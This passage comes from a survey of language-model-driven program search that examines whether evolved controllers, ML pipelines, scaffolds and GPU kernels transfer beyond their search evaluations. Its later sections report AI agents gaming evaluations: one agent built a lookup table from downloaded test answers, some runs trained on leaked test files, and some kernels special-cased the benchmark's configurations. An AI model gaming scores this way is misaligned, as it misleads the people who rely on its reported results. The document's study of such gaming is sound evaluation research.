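The collection also includes a clear case of overfitting to the episodes. Researchers wanted neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but always alternated the two. The winning networks ignored the objects and used the opposite of the last reward to predict the next. Randomising the order solved the problem.

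Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were interesting, so the collection shows that such exploits happen but doesn't measure how often.

Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the *reality gap*, and they had developed two ways to address it before language models were used for program search. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi proposed minimal simulations, in which the designer models only the features that the behaviour needs and randomly varies everything else between trials. A controller that relies on an unrealistic detail therefore does badly in some trials. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux later developed the transferability approach, which runs a few controllers on the real robot during the search and uses the differences between their simulated and real behaviour to predict how well other controllers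 will transfer. The search then favours controllers that score well in simulation and are predicted to transfer well.

Randomising a simulator only protects against exploits that depend on the properties being randomised. If a simulator randomises mass and friction but always uses explicit Euler with the same time step, a twitching limb will gain energy in every trial.

Physics exploits by programs that language models wrote are less well documented than overfitting to episodes. They may in fact be rarer, because simulators have improved since the 1990s and language models tend to write controllers that look like human ones. For example, the best pendulum program that Bosio and Mueller found pushes in the direction of motion until the pendulum is nearly upright, then switches to ordinary linear feedback. But most studies test their winners only on new episodes or new tasks inside the same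 simulator, where a numerical exploit would still score well, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the exploits are absent.

### LunarLander programs scored on ten episodes

Guo and colleagues evolved Python functions for LunarLander, a standard test in which the program reads eight numbers, such as height, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. A total reward of 200 or more counts as success. GPT-4o wrote the programs under three search methods, with about 45 model calls per run and five runs per method. The programs averaged a reward of 9.1 with FunSearch, 6.2 with EoH and 66.6 with EvoEngineer, whose prompts also describe how earlier landings failed.

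A longer EvoEngineer search, with about 200 model calls, produced a 59-line program that averaged a reward of 143.6 and succeeded in 70% of episodes. For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained a neural network with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. The network averaged a reward of 214 but succeeded in only 60% of episodes. They conclude that the evolved program is better at landing, although less consistent in reward.

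The paper does not describe separate scoring on fresh episodes, so the 143.6 may be the search score itself, the highest of many ten-episode averages. Such an average is probably noisy. If a successful landing earns about 240 points and a failure about −80, a 70% success rate gives an average of 144 with a standard error of about 46 over ten episodes. The success rates are no more reliable. They are all consistent with ten episodes per run, which would mean the evolved program made one more successful landing than PPO.

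The program's code also suggests that it depends on the simulator's parameters. It fires the main engine when the craft's falling speed exceeds 1.0 at high altitude, 0.5 at middle altitude and 0.2 near the ground, in the simulator's units. These limits suit one combination of gravity and engine power, and might leave too little height to stop if gravity were stronger or the engine weaker. Guo and colleagues report no test with altered physics.

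### EliteTable and held-out episodes

*EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) reports a much stronger test of transfer to new episodes. Farmer ran ten independent searches for control programs on each of six standard tasks, including LunarLander. Each search lasted ten generations of up to 50 programs and kept an archive of the ten best. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the programs, and the evaluator scored all of them on the same ten seeds. Farmer ran the winner from each generation on 100 other seeds only after the search had ended.

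The table gives the median scores of the winners from the first and last generations. Higher is better on every task, including those with negative scores.

| Task | Search score, first → last | Held-out score, first → last | Searches that improved on held-out episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500.0 → 500.0 | 500.0 → 500.0 | 0 of 10 |
| MountainCar | −120.3 → −114.9 | −119.2 → −107.1 | 10 of 10 |
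| Acrobot | −82.0 → −74.6 | −94.8 → −101.5 | 4 of 10 |
| LunarLander | −32.8 → 258.0 | −39.0 → 214.0 | 10 of 10 |
| BipedalWalker | −39.6 → −7.6 | −39.3 → −7.7 | 10 of 10 |
| CarRacing | 226.1 → 775.3 | 206.7 → 691.8 | 10 of 10 |

Most of the gains transferred to held-out episodes. On LunarLander and CarRacing, the held-out median rose nearly nine-tenths as much as the search median, and on MountainCar it rose more than the search median. CartPole had no room for improvement because the first winners already had the maximum score. On BipedalWalker the gain transferred in full, but the final controller was still poor, with a held-out score of −7.7 against Farmer's target of 300.

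The final LunarLander winners scored 44 points lower on held-out episodes than in the search, while the first-generation winners scored only 6 points lower. These drops give some indication of how much a score like Guo and colleagues' 143.6 could fall on fresh episodes, although the models and search methods differed.

Acrobot is the exception. The program has to swing a two-part arm above a certain height and loses one point for every step it takes. The winners became about seven steps faster on the search seeds but slower by about the same amount on the held-out ones. In individual searches, the change in held-out score ranged from a loss of 31 points to a gain of 27, with a median loss of 6.4. Farmer gives a 95% interval for the median from −18.6 to +8.0, so the experiment does not establish that the search made Acrobot programs worse, though it does show that a higher search score did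 not indicate a better program.

The likely reason is that the first generation left little room for improvement. It already contained programs that solved the task in about 82 steps, so later programs could score higher by saving a few steps on the ten scored starts. A change to one constant can do that by chance, and the archive then keeps the changed program. On LunarLander, the first winners mostly crashed, so a program had to land to score much higher, and being able to land is useful from any start.

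Farmer measured every gain relative to the first generation's winner, which was the best of about 50 programs on the same ten seeds. The study includes no human-written controller for comparison. The held-out episodes used the same simulator and settings, including gravity, so they tested only whether the programs had overfitted to the seeds.

### Kitchens, object shapes and a real robot arm

In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) changed much more than the seeds between search and testing. In one task, a simulated household robot must put an apple in the microwave, switch it on and put bread in the fridge. The researchers evolved programs in three kitchens and tested them in 26 others with different layouts, objects and lines of sight. The programs succeeded in all three search kitchens and in 78% of the new ones.

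When the search used only one kitchen, the resulting programs solved that kitchen but succeeded in only 2, 3 and 3 of all 29 kitchens across three runs. Programs from the three-kitchen search succeeded in about 80% of the same 29. Both searches used GPT-5.2 and a budget of 24 programs per generation, so most of the difference came from the two additional kitchens, since a program that has to work in three kitchens can't rely on one route to the fridge or one place to stand.

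In this study, a language model also wrote the code that turned each episode into a score. The search did not use the simulator's own test of task success, so that test provides an independent check on the score. For the best programs of each generation, the score and the success rate had a correlation of 0.92 on a robot-arm task and 0.87 in the kitchens. But a rival search method scored 0.45 out of 1 on the arm task without ever completing it.

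That task was the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four cubes, which the arm must move one at a time without placing a larger cube on a smaller one. During the search, Sygkounas and colleagues randomised the cubes' masses, contact forces, joint damping, motor strength and the errors in the position readings, much as Jakobi had recommended. The evolved programs succeeded in 97% of episodes with cubes, 87% with asymmetric objects and 63% with cylinders.

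The researchers then adjusted a small set of their best program's constants on a real Franka arm in three rounds, with help from a language model, but left its logic unchanged. The program went on to complete the puzzle in nine of ten trials, failing once because the vision system misread the scene. It measures the cubes' positions again before each move, checks its grip and retries bad placements, so it can correct many of the errors caused by inaccuracies in the simulator.

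With only ten trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Sygkounas and colleagues also had no program evolved without randomised physics to test on the arm, so the trials don't measure how much the randomisation helped. The trials do make it very unlikely that this program succeeded by exploiting the simulator's physics, because a real arm gets no energy from rounding errors.

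### Transfer of evolved learning algorithms

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) evolved learning algorithms instead of controllers. Each candidate program trains a neural network, which then controls the simulated robot. The search can rewrite five parts of the training code, such as how it processes observations and penalises prediction errors. To test transfer, Li and colleagues used the evolved algorithms to train new networks from scratch on other tasks. An evolved algorithm can therefore transfer even if none of the networks it trains would work on a second robot.

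Scoring a candidate means training a network, which is slow and noisy. The search first scored every candidate after 50,000 training steps with one random seed, and only the last five were trained for the full million steps with three seeds. When Li and colleagues trained new networks with nine of the winning algorithms, seven scored lower than they had at selection, by up to 0.071 on a scale where 1 is roughly the maximum. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the winner's curse and report the new scores.

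For the transfer test, they took four algorithms, each evolved on one walking or running task, and applied each to the other eight tasks in a set of nine. The second and third columns of the table compare the algorithms' scores with those of their own standard implementation of the same learning method, SAC. The last column compares the same scores with those they measured for two open-source SAC implementations.

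| Task used in the search | Wins over own baseline | Mean change in score | Wins over open-source baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| walker-walk | 7 of 8 | +0.097 | 3 of 8 |
| quadruped-walk | 6 of 8 | +0.083 | 2 of 8 |
| Walker2d | 2 of 8 | −0.134 | 2 of 8 |
| Humanoid | 7 of 8 | +0.157 | 3 of 8 |

The walker-walk algorithm improved on the baseline on every task except Hopper, which uses a one-legged robot. The Walker2d algorithm failed badly on several tasks and cut the score on quadruped-walk from 0.932 to 0.263. Li and colleagues attribute its poor transfer to hard-coded step thresholds, which change the algorithm's behaviour after a fixed number of training steps. They recommend schedules based on the fraction of training completed instead.

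That advice makes sense when the length of training changes, but it doesn't explain this result, because every task in the test had the same budget of one million steps. A fixed threshold therefore fell at the same fraction of training each time. The thresholds may still have done harm, because some robots learn faster than others, but a schedule based on the fraction of training completed would have had the same problem.

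Li and colleagues add that the test used only one algorithm from each source task, so the differences may come from the task or from the algorithm that happened to win there. A longer search on Walker2d later found a new algorithm that raised the score from 0.760 to 0.905, but nobody has tested whether it transfers.

The choice of baseline matters even more. Li and colleagues' own implementation was weak on several tasks, and a general repair to weak training code can help on almost any task. The median gain was 39.8% across the 17 tasks where they started the search from their own implementation, but only 2.6% on the source tasks when they started from the open-source versions. The transfer results also look weaker against the open-source versions. On cheetah-run, the walker-walk algorithm raised the score from 0.302 to 0.567, but the open-source implementation had already reached 0.713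 without evolution.

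## Machine-learning pipelines and agent scaffolds chosen on a validation set

Researchers can run a simulator for more episodes to get a better estimate, but a machine-learning task usually comes with a fixed amount of labelled data, which the search has to divide. Each candidate program trains a model on one part of the data and predicts the labels of another part, the *validation set*. Its accuracy on the validation set is the search score. The search does not use the *test set*, which supplies the held-out score. An instance is one labelled example.

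Searches of this kind produce either pipelines or agent scaffolds. A *pipeline* prepares the data, trains a model and writes out its predictions. An *agent scaffold* arranges calls to an existing language model without training anything.

Unlike in bin packing and control, a candidate pipeline often includes part of its own evaluator. The agent, a language model that can write and run code over many steps, typically decides how to split the training data, writes the code that computes the validation score and reports the result. A mistake in its program can therefore make the score wrong too.

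### MLE-bench and the selection gap

The standard test for such agents is MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent gets the task description and the training data, and submits predictions for test examples whose labels it doesn't have. MLE-bench scores the submission and works out where it would have ranked among the human entries. With N entries on the leaderboard and a rank of R, the percentile rank is

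P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1),

so finishing 101st out of 1,001 gives 90. Studies also report the medal rate, which is how often the agent would have won at least a bronze medal.

An agent can write many programs in a 24-hour run but has to choose one as its entry, and it usually picks the one with the best validation score. The *selection gap* is how far that program's test score falls below the best test score among all the programs. Suppose three pipelines have validation accuracies of 86%, 85% and 84%, and test accuracies of 80%, 83% and 81%. The agent enters the first pipeline, so the selection gap is 3 points.

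Validation also overstated the first pipeline's accuracy by 6 points, but this error is distinct from the selection gap. If validation had overstated all three pipelines by 6 points, the agent would have picked the best one and the selection gap would have been zero.

The selection gap is also only an upper limit on the loss from poor selection, because the program that scores best on the test set does so partly by luck. Ten equally good pipelines would show a gap even though no way of choosing among them could do better.

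### How AIRA2 hides its evaluation

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) describe an agent system from Meta designed partly to close this gap. They cite an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, in which choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. They say the gap arises because agents can game the scores they report themselves and because systems use the same validation set to guide the search and to pick the final entry. They add that bugs can inflate a score, the system can misread a score from a program's output, and a program can score well because of a lucky data split.

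AIRA2 takes the evaluation away from the agents:

1. Before the search begins, the system divides the labelled data at random into a training set (80%), a search set (10%) and a selection set (10%). Every run uses the same division.
2. Agents train models on the training set and never see the labels of the other two sets.
3. When an agent submits a program, the system runs it in a separate container, scores it on the search set and tells the agent only the score.
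4. After the search ends, the program with the best score on the selection set becomes the entry. MLE-bench's own test set then supplies the reported result.

To measure the effect, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the same system with agents that made their own splits and reported their own scores. They also ran a version that kept the hidden evaluation but dropped evolution, so every agent started from scratch without seeing earlier programs. The table gives the mean percentile rank on 30 MLE-bench tasks, with about three runs per task and Gemini 3.0 Pro as the model.

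| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden evaluation, evolution | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Self-reported scores, evolution | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden evaluation, no evolution | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Hidden evaluation improved results by 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72. (The paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4, which don't match its table.) The standard errors are about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The estimate is conservative in one respect, because hidden evaluation leaves the agents with a fifth less training data.

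The version without evolution did better than evolution on self-reported scores, by 7.2 points after 24 hours and 8.9 points after 72 hours. These differences are closer to the margin of error, but they suggest that a reliable score can matter more than a sophisticated search method.

### Memorised data, noise or bugs

In their hidden-evaluation runs, Hambardzumyan and colleagues found little sign that programs gradually overfit to the validation data, the usual explanation for poor test results after a long search. They picked the final entry once by the search set, which had guided 72 hours of evolution, and once by the untouched selection set. Overfitting should have made the search set a poor guide, but the two choices did almost equally well on the test set, and results continued to improve under both. The best program on the test set was only about 4 percentile points ahead.

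They conclude that the degradation in earlier work came from evaluation noise and not from memorised data. The experiment supports only the second part of this conclusion well. Agents that saw only a score on a fixed set of hidden labels did not noticeably overfit to it in three days, although statistical theory allows more overfitting in the worst case.

The other half is an inference about a different system. In the self-reporting version, agents had the validation labels and could choose how to use them, which gave them opportunities to overfit that hidden evaluation removed. Switching to hidden evaluation also kept the data split fixed, moved the scoring code out of the agents' control and set aside separate data for the final choice. The experiment changed all of these together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A version with a fixed split but visible labels would have helped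 to separate their effects.

The timing is evidence against slow memorisation. The self-reporting version was already 16.5 points behind after three hours, more than four-fifths of its final deficit. Three hours on eight GPUs is enough for a fair amount of search, but a fault that builds up over days would have produced a smaller gap by then.

Inconsistent splits can do this kind of damage immediately. Suppose two pipelines both have a true accuracy of 85%, and each is scored on 500 examples. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the pipelines are scored on different examples, the standard error of the difference between them is 2.3 points. If they are scored on the same examples and tend to fail on the same ones, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, it falls to 1.0. A fixed split therefore makes comparisons much more reliable without extra data, because most of the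 sampling error affects both pipelines equally.

Bugs are a separate problem, although Hambardzumyan and colleagues include them in what they call noise. In one competition, the agent had to predict whether people would prefer chatbot A's answer, prefer chatbot B's or call it a tie. Its score was the log-loss, which is zero only if a model always gives the right outcome a probability of 100%. A model that gives each outcome a probability of one third scores about 1.10. The agent's code stored the true outcomes as words but gave the scoring function 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels. None of them matched, so the function returned a perfect 0.0 whatever the predictions were.

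This is an unintended evaluator exploit, and the program would have scored 0.0 on new validation data too. It is worse than a lucky score because no later program can beat a log-loss of zero.

The medal results suggest, but do not establish, that failures of this sort mattered. After 24 hours, the two evolutionary versions won gold medals at nearly the same rate, 32.2% with hidden evaluation and 30.7% with self-reported scores, but their mean percentile ranks differed by 15 points. We would expect this pattern if most self-reporting runs went well and a minority went badly wrong. However, the hidden-evaluation version's smaller training set may also have limited its results at the top of the leaderboard.

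Hambardzumyan and colleagues list deliberate gaming as a cause of the gap on MLE-bench but don't measure its share. The experiment leaves lucky splits and scoring bugs as the most likely causes, in unknown proportions.

### Selection gaps in the harness study

A *harness* is the outer program that prompts a language model for code, runs the code and organises the search. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared several harnesses with the same models, hardware and time. The agents reported their own validation scores, as in the weaker version of AIRA2.

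They found the largest selection gap, 6.8 percentile points, in a search they call Best-of-N, which runs each attempt independently and keeps the one with the best reported score. No attempt could build on another's validation score, so gradual overfitting to the validation data across attempts can't explain the gap. An agent could still tune its program within one attempt. Independent attempts also tend to split the data differently and write different scoring code, which makes their scores hard to compare.

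Malena, a single agent session that runs for the full 24 hours with a few simple tools, had the smallest gap, 1.9 points. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that Malena does well because it reuses the same validation code across attempts, which agrees with the AIRA2 result. Malena could see its validation labels and reported its own scores, yet it still chose well, so consistent evaluation seems to provide much of the benefit even without secrecy. However, the gaps in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different models and the size of the gap also depends on how many programs a system produces.

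Using several agents made selection harder. The next table covers 14 of the more difficult tasks. Each cell shows the result of the entry the agent picked, then the result of the entry that did best on the test set.

| Version of Malena | Percentile rank, picked → best | Medal rate, picked → best |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 → 69.3 | 55.7% → 60.4% |
| One session that can delegate work | 63.6 → 67.4 | 45.2% → 47.0% |
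| Three parallel sessions | 67.8 → 71.8 | 52.4% → 60.7% |
| Three sessions that exchange messages | 58.9 → 68.6 | 33.3% → 53.0% |

Three parallel sessions found better programs than one, but the selection gap grew from 2.8 to 4.0 points, which cancelled about half of the improvement. When the sessions exchanged messages, the gap reached 9.7 points and the medal rate of the selected entries fell to 33.3%. This may be partly because the three agents validate in different ways, so the final selection has to compare scores on different scales.

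Brilliantov and colleagues accept that some of the gap is unavoidable noise, but they want harness designers to prioritize narrowing it. The effect sizes support this. The largest difference in percentile rank among the tree-search strategies and Best-of-N was 2.7 points (95% interval −1.4 to 6.6), whereas better selection alone could have raised Best-of-N by up to 6.8 points.

They also warn that their study lacks statistical power. They consider it well supported that Malena does no worse than the more elaborate harnesses, but some of the intervals are too wide for strong claims about effect sizes. The same warning applies to most of this field. Published results on MLE-bench rarely use more than three runs per task, and the margin between two systems can be smaller than the spread between runs of one system.

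Noisy selection of programs can also hide real differences between search methods. With self-reported scores, Brilliantov and colleagues found no significant difference between tree search and independent attempts. With AIRA2's hidden evaluation, evolution beat independent attempts by 7.8 points after 24 hours. The studies differ in other ways, including the number of GPUs, but a better search helps little if the harness then picks the wrong program.

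Brilliantov and colleagues also tested Malena on NatureBench, a set of research tasks taken from published papers. They counted a task as a success if the run with the best test score beat the published result. Malena succeeded on 21.7% of tasks with one model and 26.7% with another. Someone who had to choose a run without knowing the test scores would probably succeed less often.

### FML-bench and the size of the validation gain

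A selection gap shows whether a system picked the right program, but not how much of the validation gain carries over to the test set. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this transfer. It tested six agents on 18 research tasks, each starting from an established baseline program, with up to 100 validation runs per search. The benchmark's own software ran every validation in the same way, then ran the program with the best validation score once on a held-out test set. Each agent attempted each task three times, for a total of 324 searches, all with GPT-5.4.

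Zou and colleagues express a gain over the baseline as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible scores. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% is therefore a gain of 0.10. Their validation–test gap is the difference between the gain on validation data and the gain on test data, without its sign:

gap = |validation gain − test gain|.

The average gap ranged from 0.025 for The AI Scientist v2, a tree-search agent, to 0.045 for OpenEvolve. These gaps are unsigned, so a gap of 0.03 could mean that the program did better on the validation set than on the test set, or the reverse. The figures therefore can't show directly that agents overfitted.

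The gaps between validation and test results limit how much overfitting there can have been. OpenEvolve's average test gain was 0.151. Even if validation had overstated the test result every time, its average validation gain would have been about 0.196, so at least 77% of it carried over to the test set. The same calculation gives 89% for The AI Scientist v2 and between 77% and 87% for the other four agents. These percentages are somewhat too high, because Zou and colleagues count a result below the baseline as zero rather than as a loss.

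Most of the gains therefore transferred to new data from the same tasks. The chosen program failed to beat the baseline on the test set in all three rounds for only 4 of the 108 agent-task combinations. Agents with larger gaps didn't perform clearly worse. The correlation between the gap and the test gain was slightly positive (0.097) and not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Zou and colleagues had taken validation out of the agents' control, much as AIRA2 does. The small gaps fit the view that a consistent evaluator prevents much of the trouble, but the study can't test that view because it had no comparison version in which agents reported their own validation scores.

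### Fifty scaffolds and a thirty-question exam

Gideoni and colleagues' scaffold experiment separates noise from other causes more clearly, because they reran the winners on the same questions. The questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. They used the 2024 exam for validation and the 2025 exam for testing. To answer each question, a scaffold could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times.

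Running a scaffold on these questions takes many model calls and typically costs $1 to $10, so searches try few scaffolds and test each one briefly. Gideoni and colleagues evaluated 50 scaffolds that a stronger model had written independently. They compared these with the results of two evolutionary systems, ShinkaEvolve, which evaluated about 60 scaffolds, and ADAS, which ran up to 90 evaluations. Each scaffold's search score was based on three attempts at each question, or 90 answers in total.

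Majority vote asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. Nobody had selected it for its score on the 2024 exam, so its fall of about 5 points on the 2025 exam shows roughly how much harder that exam was. The searched scaffolds fell by more than 10 points. If the 2025 exam was harder by the same amount for every scaffold, at least 5 points or so of their fall must have another cause.

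Noise could account for most of this. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a majority-vote score to 0.5 points would take more than 60 attempts at each question. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so with three attempts the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. The best score among 50 equally good scaffolds would then overstate that scaffold's true accuracy by about 2.25 standard deviations, or 5 points, through the winner's curse alone. The overstatement would be smaller if the scaffolds differed in quality, and larger if their answers varied more than a majority vote does.

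The reruns confirm that noise contributed to the winning scores. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the winners with ten attempts at each question, their accuracy on the 2024 exam fell below the scores they had been selected on. The questions were the same, so the drop can't be explained by a harder exam or by overfitting to particular questions. The apparent differences between the search methods also shrank. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from the independent batch in a single comparison.

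More attempts can't make up for a small number of questions, however. Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 answers for a final result, which here means ten attempts at each of 30 questions. If the model's chance of success varies between questions with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the average over 30 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, no matter how many attempts the model makes. This error mostly cancels when two scaffolds answer the same questions, but not when scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams are compared. Without majority vote as a control, the drop between the two exams would therefore have meant little.

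### Why the evaluation cascade helped

Testing every scaffold thoroughly would take too much computation, so Gideoni and colleagues used an *evaluation cascade*, in which a short test eliminates the weak scaffolds and only the promising ones go on to a longer test. For example, if the 50 scaffolds first make three attempts at each of 30 questions, they produce 4,500 answers. The ten best then make ten new attempts at each question, which adds 3,000. The total of 7,500 is half the number needed to give all 50 scaffolds ten attempts at each question.

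If the final choice uses only the new answers, a lucky score in the initial test can get a scaffold into the final but can't affect which finalist is chosen. The noise in each score also falls from about 2.2 to 1.2 points. With ten equally good finalists, the winner's score would be about 1.9 points too high, compared with 5 in the original search.

Gideoni and colleagues choose among finalists by calculating each scaffold's *probability of dominance*, the chance that it scores highest when one run of each scaffold is drawn at random, with ties shared. Suppose scaffold X scored 50, 53 and 47 in three runs, and scaffold Y scored 48, 52 and 46. X wins six of the nine possible pairings, so its probability of dominance over Y is 67%. Unlike the averages, 50 and 48.7, this probability shows how uncertain the choice is.

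The cascade picked a better scaffold from the independent batch, and that scaffold held up on the 2025 exam. But it did no better than a ten-call majority vote, with a 49.5% chance of beating the vote in a single comparison. A cascade helps identify the best program a search has found but can't improve the programs themselves, so if the best scaffold in the batch was about as good as majority vote, even perfect selection would only have produced a tie.

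Majority vote may also be hard to beat under these rules. It uses all ten permitted calls to answer the question, whereas a more elaborate scaffold might use some for planning or criticism. The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of mathematics question, so searches may still find better scaffolds for other models or kinds of question.

### Overfitting and gaming

The scaffold experiment is good evidence of noise because repeating the same test lowered the winning scores. A small search in the cua-speedrun paper (2026) looks much more like overfitting. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on the validation data fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but none of the improvement transferred to a model held out of the search, where the error went from 3.90 to 4.00. The slight increase there doesn't show that the search did harm, since it comes from one model, but the validation error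 of 0.01 didn't indicate how accurate the method was on the held-out model.

Such a low error can arise without much tuning. If the errors of 34 methods were random and uniformly distributed between 0 and 5 points, the smallest would average about 0.14. A search that adjusts its methods after seeing each result can reach an even lower error.

The clearest examples of gaming are in AIRA2's results on another benchmark, AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning research tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran the system on these tasks, and it beat the best recorded result on 11 of them. They then read all the solution code by hand and found that six of the 11 results were clean and five raised concerns.

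In the worst case, on a set of questions about company finances, the agent downloaded the dataset's original repository, extracted the answers to the test questions and built a lookup table from them. Its trained model answered only the questions that the table missed. The program scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78. On a task that involved working out what pronouns refer to, all three winning runs trained on a public file that contained the benchmark's test examples.

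The other three cases are less clear. On a programming task, the agent used a model that had probably seen similar or identical problems in its original training. On two tasks about pairs of sentences, it chose models that other people had already trained for nearly the same purpose. Using such models is sensible engineering if the aim is good predictions, but it shows little about whether the agent can invent a better method.

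A held-out score would not have exposed the lookup table, because the table contained the held-out answers. The selection gap could have been zero, and every rerun would have scored 1.0. Hiding the labels inside the evaluator doesn't help when the same labels are on the internet. Only reading the code or writing new questions would have revealed the problem.

Brilliantov and colleagues report that faults in how MLE-bench prepared three of their tasks left test answers in files the agent could read. In a kidney-imaging task, for example, the folder of test images also contained the outlines the agent was supposed to predict. The team repaired these tasks before comparing Malena with other harnesses, but their selection gaps of 6.8 and 1.9 points come from the original versions.

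Hambardzumyan and colleagues' 30 tasks include the same three competitions, but agents did not necessarily use the leaks. In one of the three, where the task is to estimate a smartphone's position, the leaked file recorded the reference route, yet AIRA2 with Gemini 3.0 was only at the 9th percentile after 72 hours.

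## GPU kernels that recognise the benchmark's configurations

A GPU program receives a description of the test as part of its input, whereas a machine-learning pipeline has to find leaked answers before it can use them. A *kernel* is a function that the main processor launches on the GPU, where thousands of threads run it at once on different data. The same kernel usually has to handle many configurations. A heat-flow simulation might get a grid of 256 by 256 points or one of 1,024 by 1,024, and a cryptographic kernel might calculate with one of several primes. These values arrive as arguments, so a kernel can use a single comparison to pick out the evaluator's configurations and run special code for them. Behaviour that depends on such a comparison is called *fingerprinting*.

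Specialising code for a known configuration can be a legitimate optimisation. If the compiler knows that a loop will run exactly 64 times, it can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in registers, the fastest memory on the chip. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) argues that hand-written kernels beat general library code mainly for this reason, so testing them on other shapes would measure robustness instead of the quality of the optimisation. This objection to testing other shapes is fair when users need only one shape, but it is weaker against Gallego's experiment on GPU programs, where the task descriptions required kernels to work with whatever values they were given.

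### Twenty-two tasks and one configuration held back

The tasks came in two suites, both for Apple's M1 Pro chip. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) introduced ten scientific computing tasks, such as Fourier transforms and fluid simulations, where outputs may differ slightly from the reference. Metal-ZK added twelve cryptographic tasks, where outputs must match exactly. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) each attempted every task once, which gave 65 completed runs.

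Each run began with a working but unoptimised kernel. In every round, the model received the task description, its last attempt and the best kernel so far, with results for both, and wrote one new kernel. Most runs lasted 10 to 15 rounds, although one task had 25.

The evaluator ran each kernel on three configurations. On each one it measured f, the kernel's speed as a fraction of the most that the hardware could sustain, given its limits on arithmetic and memory traffic. The search score was the geometric mean

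S = (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/3),

or zero if any output was wrong on any configuration. Doubling the speed on one configuration multiplies this score by 2^(1/3), or 1.26, whichever configuration it is. A large gain on one can therefore outweigh small losses on the other two. In a simulation of magnetism called the Ising model, Opus's winning kernel ran about 4% slower than the starting kernel on the two larger grids, but its score was 13% higher. That implies a gain of about 57% on the smallest grid.

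A fourth configuration, which differed in size, prime or data distribution, was held out of the search. The evaluator ran the final incumbent on it once, after the last round.

### Sixteen failures among 53 wins

Gallego counts a run as a win if the search score rose by at least 5%, and as a transfer if the kernel was also correct and at least 5% faster on the held-out configuration. Of 53 wins, 16 (30%) failed to transfer. If the wins were independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be about 20% to 44%.

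| What went wrong | Wins | Held-out speed, relative to the starting kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel tuned to the scored configurations | 9 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| Wrong output from code the search never ran | 2 | none (incorrect) |
| Method relied on the statistics of the test data or sizes | 3 | 0.94, 0.97, 1.02 |
| Hardware already at its limit | 2 | 1.00, 1.01 |

Most of the failures were mild. Twelve of the 16 kernels ran within 12% of the starting kernel's speed, so their users would have lost little beyond the promised gain. Two were three to four times slower than the starting kernel, and two gave wrong answers.

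The two cases in the last row are benign. Gemini's kernel for a number-theoretic transform, the integer version of a Fourier transform, achieved a 1.40× speedup in the search, mostly on small inputs. The held-out input was so large that memory traffic limited the speed of both the old and new kernels. The other case is the kernel that, like its starting version, ran at 97% of the hardware limit.

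Many of the successful transfers were to substantially different configurations. Opus's kernel for an operation on elliptic curves ran 2.70 times as fast as the starting kernel in the search and 2.71 times as fast on a different curve. The kernel takes the prime from its arguments and passes it to every arithmetic operation, so a new prime needs no new code. In Metal-ZK, 19 wins transferred without special code for a held-out configuration named in the task description. Nine of these gained at least as much on the held-out configuration as in the search.

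### The fast path for degree 2

The clearest fingerprint appeared in a task called sumcheck, one step in a method for proving that a long calculation is correct. The kernel receives d tables of numbers. It takes a pair of entries from each table, draws a straight line through each pair, and multiplies the values of the d lines together at the points 0, 1, …, d. With two tables and the pairs (a₀, a₁) and (b₀, b₁), it needs three products:

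a₀b₀, a₁b₁ and (2a₁ − a₀)(2b₁ − b₀).

All three search configurations had d = 2. In the fourth round, Opus added a branch that computes these products directly when d is 2 and uses a general loop for every other value. The final kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the starting kernel in the search, but only 0.90 times as fast on the held-out configuration, which had d = 3 and a different prime. The task description forbade fixing configuration values at compile time. The kernel complies because it reads d at run time before branching on it.

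The held-out configuration changed both the degree and the prime, so the branch on the degree may not account for the whole loss. When Gallego repeated the run with fresh samples from Opus, the new winner had no such branch. It used a faster multiplication for the prime in the search and kept the starting code for the other prime. This kernel ran at 5.3 times the starting speed in the search and 0.89 times on the held-out configuration. Further tests traced the difference to the prime. The kernel ran at 3.7 to 11 times the starting speed with the search's prime and 0.85 to 1.17 times with the other. Gemini's original winner had much the same fault, running at 7.27 times the starting speed in the search and 0.93 times on the held-out configuration.

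GPT-5.5's winner ran 4.28 times as fast as the starting kernel on the held-out configuration, so there was room for improvement there. Opus's fast path was also a real improvement for d = 2. A user could keep it by calling the evolved kernel only for the configurations where it was faster, and the starting kernel for all others.

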